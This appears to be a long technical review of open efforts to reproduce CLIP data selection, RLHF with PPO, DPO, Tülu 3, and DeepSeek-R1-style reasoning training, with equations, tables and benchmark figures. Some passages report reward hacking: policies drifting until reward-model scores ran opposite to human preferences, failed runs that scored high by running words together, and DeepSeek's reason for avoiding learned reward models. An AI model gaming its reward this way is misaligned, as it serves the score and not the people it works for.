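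Other teams have built on the selection method that Xu and colleagues rebuilt. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the same rule to microscope images, with a cap of 5,000 for each combination of cell type and structure. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing captions does not balance the images, and adds a step that groups similar images and samples across the groups.

Careful data selection can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a B/32 model trained on 33 million images chosen to cover particular kinds of object. It reached 61.5% on ImageNet, about two percentage points below OpenAI's model, with 1/22 of the training compute.

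## Open reproductions of training from human feedback

OpenAI published the method behind CLIP but did not release the data. For an early result in training from human feedback, by contrast, it released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries but only enough code to run its smaller models. The replication therefore depended mostly on coding choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) further trains a base language model, which only continues text, to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it to make assistants such as ChatGPT.

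### Three stages

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on examples written by people, in this case the summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts.
2. Reward model. People look at two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. A copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to output a single score $r$, learns to predict their choices. It gives summary A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$ of beating summary B, so a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%.
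3. Policy optimisation. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes new summaries, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

In the third stage, the quantity to maximise for a post $x$ and a summary $y$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the summary and $\pi_{SFT}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it. The second term, called the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Without it, the policy drifts towards text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to their preferences.

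Human judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the third stage. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old, PPO maximises the average of

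$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value model, predicted. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose an update has made a token 1.5 times as likely. If the token's advantage is +1, the formula gives 1.2 instead of 1.5, so making the token even likelier doesn't raise the objective. If its advantage is −1, the formula gives the full −1.5, so training can still make the token less likely.

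PPO also needs a lot of memory because it has to hold the policy, the value model, the reward model and the original fine-tuned model at the same time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at nearly four times the policy's size, which often forces developers to split models of more than 7 billion parameters across several GPUs.

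### How much of PPO was in the code

Before PPO, many researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits each update by solving a problem that takes more computation. PPO scored higher, and researchers generally credited its clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined OpenAI's released code and identified nine other techniques that the PPO paper left out or barely described. One divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, another gradually lowers the learning rate, and a third sets the network's initial weights in a particular random pattern.

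They trained simulated robots to walk and hop with and without these techniques, using at least 80 runs for each average score:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO with the extra techniques beat plain TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Without them, PPO trailed TRPO by 56 points on the first task and led by only 99 and 88 on the others, so most of its advantage came from the techniques. On Humanoid, TRPO beat PPO when both used them. Engstrom and colleagues also tested PPO without clipping, using the best combination of the other techniques. This version scored between 13% below and 3% above standard PPO.

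These experiments used small networks to control simulated bodies, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models. The techniques weren't secret, since OpenAI had published the code, but someone who worked only from the paper would have built a much weaker PPO and had no way of knowing why.

In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Shengyi Huang and four colleagues later listed every such choice they could find. Thirteen apply to any task, nine to Atari games, nine to robots, and six to special kinds of network or action. One is a small constant in the optimizer that prevents division by zero. OpenAI set it to $10^{-5}$, while the default in the PyTorch library is $10^{-8}$. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention the constant, and its code had no setting for it.

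The replicators also found that OpenAI's own versions of PPO gave different results. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored 275 in the original paper, 114 in OpenAI's benchmark of a later revision, and 409 when the replicators ran the final revision. Anyone who wants to match OpenAI's PPO therefore has to choose which version to match.

### Reproducing the summaries

Huang next turned to RLHF. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) rewrote OpenAI's first RLHF code, from 2019, for current software in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) then reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They chose summarisation because summaries are short and much easier to judge than an assistant's answers to arbitrary requests, and because they could use OpenAI's human comparisons instead of hiring people to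 make new ones.

They trained Pythia models, EleutherAI's fully open family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the whole pipeline with four random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) at each size. To keep it simple, they used one learning rate for everything, where OpenAI's rates had varied with the stage and the size of the model:

| Stage | OpenAI, 1.3 billion | OpenAI, 6.7 billion | Huang and colleagues, all sizes |
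|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $63.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $28.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reward model | $15 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| PPO | $15 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Huang and colleagues write that OpenAI ran separate searches for all three stages, but OpenAI's appendix describes a more limited search for the third, PPO. OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates for each of the first two stages and kept the best of three to ten seeds for the reward model. For PPO, it relied on "small amounts of experimentation" and extrapolation between model sizes, possibly because a PPO run took about 320 GPU-days at 6.7 billion parameters.

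The single learning rate was enough to reproduce the trend that larger models do better at every stage of training. The reward models predicted human choices correctly 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time as size increased. By comparison, OpenAI's labellers had agreed with one another only 72% of the time. After PPO, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred to the Reddit users' own nearly 80% of the time.

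It is harder to say whether the reproduction matched OpenAI's models. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the Reddit users' summaries about 70% of the time, but people did the judging, so that figure can't be compared directly with the reproduction's. Huang and colleagues could directly compare their models only with OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models beat it, but both are larger, so that doesn't establish parity at equal size. Length also complicates the comparison, because PPO models write longer summaries and the judge may favor them for that reason. But PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

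### The runs that failed

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which, multiplied by the penalty coefficient $\beta = 0.05$, lowered their reward by about 2.5 and 4.3 points. They gained more than that from the reward model, so they scored higher than the runs that went well on the objective that PPO maximizes. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the Reddit users' less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

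A team that ran only one seed might have had one of these runs and concluded that the published method did not work. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) likewise found the KL penalty critical to keeping PPO stable. It also suggests that reports about another technique, a bonus for varied output, contradict each other because the bonus's effect is very sensitive to the chosen value and to how people code it.

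### What breaks when a detail is wrong

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details. Four of them show how a mistake spreads.

- Ending the summary. Each training example finishes with an end-of-text marker, followed by padding that brings all the examples to the same length. Programmers commonly use the same marker for both. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding symbol.
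- Reading the reward. The reward model produces a number at every token, but it learns from people's choices only at the end marker. In a typical example the numbers before the marker are almost all negative, running from about −4 to −7, while the one at the marker is 0.65. Code that reads the score one position too early gives the policy a meaningless reward. If the policy never writes an end marker, no valid score exists, and Huang and colleagues assign −1. They suspect OpenAI did the same, because its 2019 code did.
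- Normalising the reward. OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged 0. PPO itself doesn't care about a constant shift, but the fixed −1 does. If a team skipped this step and its Reddit summaries happened to average −5, a summary with no end marker would score better than a typical human one, and PPO would teach the model to ramble.
- Switching off dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO's ratio $\rho$ should be exactly 1 before the first update, because the model hasn't changed yet. With dropout on, the same model gives slightly different probabilities each time, so PPO clips noise and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

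When the policy writes a summary, padding must come before the post so that the model continues from the post's last word. During reward-model training, padding comes at the end. Switching sides changed the largest reward model's average score by only 0.0005, as long as the code marked which tokens to ignore.

OpenAI's paper gives the distribution of the reward model's starting weights as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, because the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the paper's value is the variance and the code's is the standard deviation. Taking the paper's value as the standard deviation would make the starting weights 64 times too small in a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

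Most of these explanations rest on reasoning and on reading OpenAI's code. Huang and colleagues report an ablation of only one such detail, reward whitening, which rescales the scores in each batch and was part of OpenAI's 2019 code. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, but the difference in preference largely disappeared at equal lengths. The replication therefore shows that the 20-odd choices together were enough to reproduce the results, but not how much each one contributed.

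The summarization experiments also did not reveal every problem found in larger systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that PPO made a 175-billion-parameter model worse at standard language tasks. OpenAI reduced the decline by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates.

### Imitating ChatGPT

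After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most outsiders collected its answers and trained open models to copy them, as a shortcut to avoid rebuilding the RLHF pipeline. Vicuna was one of these models, and its developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the shortcut in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They gathered conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT. Around 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better.

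Tests of ability gave a different picture. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

General imitation made the models less accurate, but their style came to resemble ChatGPT's closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Raters without expert knowledge were apparently responding to confident, well-organised answers. The copies were also less likely to produce toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests.

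Imitating one narrow task worked much better. The 13-billion model closed seven of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT after training on similar factual questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would improve broad ability far more than extra imitation data, because scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but barely changed with the amount of data. The largest model they tried had 13 billion parameters, and they did not try RLHF, so the result applies to cheap copying of a much stronger system. They expected imitation to work well between two groups with equally good base models.

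### A way around PPO

Other researchers got rid of most of the engineering. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, trains directly on pairs of answers, with $y_c$ the one people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the reward model's loss with the score $r$ replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{SFT})$. The policy thus serves as its own reward model. DPO needs no value model or clipping, and the policy writes no new text during training, so a programmer has far fewer places to go wrong.

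The simplification may have a drawback. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO on the same comparisons as a separate reward model, in the same order, DPO's built-in score predicted human choices less accurately than the reward model did. This held for all three model sizes and all four seeds, though they did not measure whether the summaries were worse as a result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, still describes PPO as an important baseline in open pipelines.

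### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the most complete open recipe of this period. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) included data, code, tests and intermediate models for every stage of training after pretraining. At the time, no developer with a model in the top 50 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, had released its data for this phase.

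Tülu 3 starts from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 base models and applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It uses DPO because it was simpler and faster, and leaves out the more demanding comparison with PPO. Its version of DPO divides the log-probabilities of each answer by the answer's length, because both people and models tend to favour long answers.

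Their preference data came from GPT-4o, which rated answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. These ratings produced up to 354,192 preference pairs. The choice of judge hardly mattered on a trial set, where models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3 across the tests and those trained on ratings from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2.

The table compares the 70-billion version with three closed models of its day and with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

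| Model | Average over 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.7 |

Lambert and colleagues tuned their recipe on these tests and had to estimate a few of the closed models' scores. GPT-4o mini scored an implausibly low 36.3 on DROP, a reading test, against 70.2 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because it answered in the wrong format. Without DROP, Tülu's lead over GPT-4o mini shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.8. A later 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu averaged 80.7 on a slightly different set of ten tests, against 81.6 for GPT-4o.

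The comparison with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is the most informative, because Meta trained that model from the same base model with its own unpublished data. Tülu leads by 2.1 points on average, but the whole lead comes from two tests, one of safety and one of chat quality. On the other ten, Llama averages 78.0 and Tülu 77.7. So whatever Meta withheld about this phase gave it no measurable advantage on these tests over an open team that could use GPT-4o.

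The institute has since applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own fully open OLMo 2 models.

### Engineering, data or secrecy

OpenAI released its human preference data for summaries, which had taken thousands of hours to label, so reproductions did not have to collect their own. Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. By 2024 a model could do the labelling, as GPT-4o did for Tülu. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with human feedback, so Tülu still depended indirectly on people's preferences. GPT-4o also remained clearly better at chat, scoring 65.0 on AlpacaEval 2 against 51.4 for the largest Tülu model. Private preference data should help most on that kind of test, so it may still have given OpenAI an advantage.

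Engineering problems delayed the replication of PPO more than data problems did. OpenAI had published the equations, the comparisons and most of the settings by 2020, but nobody openly reproduced the improvement with model size until 2024. Even well-resourced teams ran into bugs in shared software. Lambert and colleagues noticed early on that their models were weaker than ones trained with other software, and traced most of the gap to a popular library that averaged errors incorrectly when it split a batch. If one answer has 10 tokens and another has 1,000, this method gives each token of the short answer 100 times the weight of each token in the long one.

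If OpenAI had released its training code in 2020, Huang and colleagues could have read most of their 20-odd details from it instead of inferring them. It is therefore reasonable to attribute part of the engineering burden to the withheld code. That part was mainly extra time, much of which DPO made avoidable.

In 2023, attempts to reproduce assistants like ChatGPT were limited mainly by their base models. Gudibande and colleagues judged OpenAI's base model to be stronger than any open one, and training open models to copy ChatGPT's answers could not make up the difference. Tülu 3 matched closed assistants the following year, starting from far stronger base models that Meta had publicly released.

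## Reasoning models: reproducing o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, soon after open recipes for training assistants had caught up with closed ones, OpenAI announced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed o1's results in mathematics and programming and said that it had used reinforcement learning, but did not disclose the algorithm, data or settings. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results, and published its weights and a description of its core method. Outsiders trying to reproduce these models therefore had much more information about R1 than about o1.

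### Guessing at o1

With so little information, many outsiders tried methods they already knew. One was tree search, as in AlphaZero, but over solution steps instead of chess moves. Another was the process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so its scores can guide which branches a search continues.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce o1 and later attempts to rebuild R1. In rStar-Math, one small language model proposed steps, another ranked them during a search, and the researchers improved the two models together over several rounds. PRIME avoided labelling individual steps by deriving step rewards from a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

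Such methods made small models considerably better at mathematics, but they could not show how o1 worked because OpenAI had published nothing to check them against. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, so outsiders could not train on it.

R1 then showed that neither method was necessary to match o1's results. Guo, Yang and colleagues write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that they avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether these scored steps or whole answers, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scores during long training runs. Instead, a simple program checked R1's final answers. OpenAI may still have used a more elaborate method for o1.

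By spring 2025, DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had outscored o1-preview, the early version of o1, on one mathematics exam. It started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so its result relied on R1 rather than on working out what OpenAI had done.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. To train R1, it started with a few thousand readable solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own checked answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

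The main test in this field is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its 30 questions, split across two papers, all have whole-number answers, so they are easy to mark automatically. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and R1 reached 79.8%.

DeepSeek released both models' weights and named the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had published in 2024. It did not release the training questions or, at first, most of the settings. In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues still listed both as missing.

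### How GRPO works

GRPO is a simplified form of PPO that drops the value model, which predicts how well an answer will turn out. That prediction is hard to make in the middle of a long solution that may later correct itself, so GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question.

The model writes a group of $G$ answers to a question, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Its advantage is

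$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training maximises the average of $J_i$ over the group, where

$$J_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

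and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping are the same as in PPO, and the last term is the KL penalty, measured here from a reference model.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly convenience. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse when $\lambda$ was 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1. This setting controls how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens. At 0.95, the signal shrinks to about $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, over 100 tokens, and reasoning models write thousands. A team that kept the default could easily have concluded that PPO was unsuitable for reasoning.

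### From 30 to 50

DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on Alibaba's open-weight base model Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 47 on AIME 2024. Outsiders could therefore repeat the experiment from the same starting point, without the differences in base models that had confounded most earlier comparisons of training methods.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, did so at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their first run, with plain GRPO, scored 30. They then added five changes, one after another, and measured the result each time:

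| Training method | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 | 2 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (the full DAPO method) | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 | |

- Overlong filtering. Training sets a maximum length and cuts off any answer that exceeds it. By default such an answer counts as wrong, so a sound solution gets the same punishment as a bad one if it runs too long. The filter leaves these answers out of the loss.
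- Higher upper clip. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase. A token at 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, which is no cap at all. The model therefore reinforces its habits easily and unusual choices slowly, and its answers soon become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. At the maximum rate, a token needs 22 rounds to climb from 1% to 50% under the old limit, and 16 under the new one.
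- Soft length penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Beyond that the penalty grows steadily, to a full point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens thus earns 0.5 instead of 1.
- Token-level loss. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which this rule hardly punished. They gave every token the same weight.
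- Dynamic sampling. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a question 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups. DAPO discards such groups and generates new ones until the batch is full.

No other replication of R1 measures the missing details so directly. But the gains don't reliably rank the five changes, because each gain depends on which changes Yu and colleagues had already made. Dynamic sampling, which they added last, produced the largest gain, eight points. But when they added it to a baseline setting, it reached the same performance in fewer steps, so the eight points may depend partly on the other four changes.

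The smallest gains may be noise. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question, or 960 answers per score, which leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 points in each score and up to 2.3 in the difference between two. The table gives one score per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs. They measured every change on the same exam they used for the headline result, so some of the gain may be specific to those 30 questions.

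They trained only on 17,000 math questions, which they had rewritten so that every answer was an integer. For example, they changed a question whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ to ask for the sum $11 + 2 + 6 = 19$. Integer answers keep the checking program from misreading a formula. The table doesn't show how much the cleaner data helped, because all five changes concern the algorithm.

DAPO took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but this isn't a compute multiplier of 2, because dynamic sampling generates many answers and then discards them. Beating DeepSeek's score of 47 shows that Yu and colleagues found settings that were good enough, not that they found the ones DeepSeek used.

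### The settings DeepSeek published later

DeepSeek disclosed many of the missing details when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. The table compares DeepSeek's figures for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning with DAPO's.

| Setting | DeepSeek-R1, first stage | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per round of generation | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Answers per update | 512 | 512 |
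| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Longest answer (tokens) | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| KL penalty $\beta$ | 0.001 | none |
| Clip $\varepsilon$ | 10 | 0.2 below, 0.28 above |

The two teams had chosen the same batch sizes but very different clip ratios. Taken literally, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows a token's probability to rise elevenfold in a round, from 0.01 to 0.11, and sets no lower limit on how far it can fall. Guo and colleagues write that the clip ratio "plays a crucial role in training", because a low value cuts off learning for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. *DeepSeek-R1*'s list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clip.

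The Leela project had a similar experience with AlphaZero's search constant. An outsider who knew only the algorithm would naturally have used 0.2, the value in most software. Yu and colleagues noticed the symptom and moved the setting in the right direction, but only to 0.28. Their gain of two points is little evidence of what a value of 10 would have done. They released their code, so another team could test that value. However, DeepSeek used it to train R1 itself, and may have used a different one for the Qwen run that scored 47.

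DeepSeek may also have needed overlong filtering less because it allowed longer answers. The paper on another model, Skywork-OR1, found that a similar filter stopped helping later in training, when the model's limit had reached about 32,000 tokens. DAPO's six-point gain from the filter may therefore be partly due to its shorter limit. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of its 10,400 steps, and performance jumped.

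The KL penalty probably misled some replicators too. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that it limited how much responses grew in length, and Skywork found that it made AIME scores level off. DeepSeek kept the penalty but, every 400 steps, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. A team that copied the penalty without the replacement would have penalized its model for moving away from its starting point.

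The later paper also gave more detail on data and cost. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Heise's *Deepseek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips and that the January version had given no figures for cost or hardware.

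DeepSeek released only samples of the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a researcher who also published a critical review of the study, criticizes the main text for describing the data in a single sentence. The supplementary material is much more detailed, but its counts and descriptions aren't enough to rerun the training.

### Other routes from the same base model

Several teams used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, and Zhang and colleagues collected their AIME 2024 scores:

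| Project | Main differences from DeepSeek's GRPO | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VAPO | Restores PPO's value model, with extra training for it | 60.4 |
| DAPO | Five changes to GRPO | 50.0 |
| SRPO | Trains on mathematics first, then adds code | 50.0 |
| VC-PPO | PPO with a value model trained in advance | 48.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$, on 129,000 questions | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek | | 47.0 |

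All five passed DeepSeek's score within about four months, and three of them used the value model that GRPO had removed, so no single withheld trick was necessary to reach 47. However, VAPO and VC-PPO share researchers with DAPO, which means the five results are not fully independent.

The choice of base model made a much larger difference than any of this. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, scored between 71 and 78, depending on the version of the paper. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Size was not the only property of the base model that mattered. Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.4 after reinforcement learning on a base model that Xiaomi trained itself, ahead of four of the five 32-billion-parameter replications.

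### Secrets in the base model

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math base models, before any reinforcement learning, on five mathematics tests with different prompt templates, the standard wording around each question. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Alibaba's template and 0.0% with the one DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

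The prompt template can make reinforcement learning look far more powerful than it is. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 7.9% with DeepSeek's template and at 33.1% without one, and training on suitable questions brought it to about 40% either way, a gain of 32 points with the template and 7 without. Yu and colleagues report that their model rose from near 0% to 50% on AIME. Some of that gain may also be recovery from an unsuitable prompt, although they used a different Qwen model.

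Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, so that its "base" models already resembled fine-tuned ones. They tested whether such data matters using Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, but it worked much better after they had pretrained the model further on mathematical text, and also when they added questions with answers.

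Most R1 replications therefore also depend on details that Alibaba has not disclosed. Alibaba keeps Qwen2.5's training data private, so even a project like DAPO, which released its own code and questions, is open only about the training done on top of the base model.

R1's results may also depend on the training data of its base model, V3. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose. According to Scientific American, the company also says that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, which matters because Americans have accused DeepSeek of distillation. An outsider who trained a base model on text without those answers might not get the same result from the same reinforcement learning.

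### A flaw that the replications shared

Guo and colleagues presented R1-Zero's steadily longer answers as a sign that it was learning to reason, and described an "aha moment" when it began to write "wait" and reconsider its work. Liu and colleagues questioned both observations.

When given 500 mathematics questions, DeepSeek-V3-Base already reconsidered its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but reconsidering did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

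Part of the growth in length may come from GRPO's formula, which divides by the answer's length $L_i$. Each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a quarter of the penalty given to each token of a 1,000-token one. This favours longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is correct. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and attributes much of it to training on incorrect answers.

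Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, but if eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" removed GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO, reached similar accuracy in the paper's tests, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

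Other teams also reported that their models' answers grew longer, partly because they shared DeepSeek's mistake of dividing by the answer's length. Several of them had used PPO, whose formula does not contain this length bias, but when Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source PPO programs, all five divided by the length anyway. *$\lambda$-GRPO* (2025) still describes the fixes in DAPO and Dr. GRPO as heuristic, since each chooses another fixed way to share the reward among tokens.

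### Copying R1's answers

The quickest way to a strong reasoning model was to skip reinforcement learning. R1 shows its reasoning, so anyone could collect its solutions and fine-tune another model on them. DeepSeek did this itself, and its distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. Others soon matched it:

| Project | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
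| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek scored 47 with reinforcement learning and 72.6 by training on R1's solutions. Training on only 1,000 of R1's solutions was enough to score higher than DAPO. The comparison slightly favors the models trained on R1's solutions, because every project in the table except AM started from Qwen's instruction-tuned model, which is stronger than the base model.

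This result is much better than those of earlier ChatGPT imitations, probably because R1's solutions show each step and developers could check the answers and discard wrong ones. Like other distillation, this method shows how to copy a model but not how to create the original, and it would not have worked on o1 because OpenAI kept its reasoning hidden.

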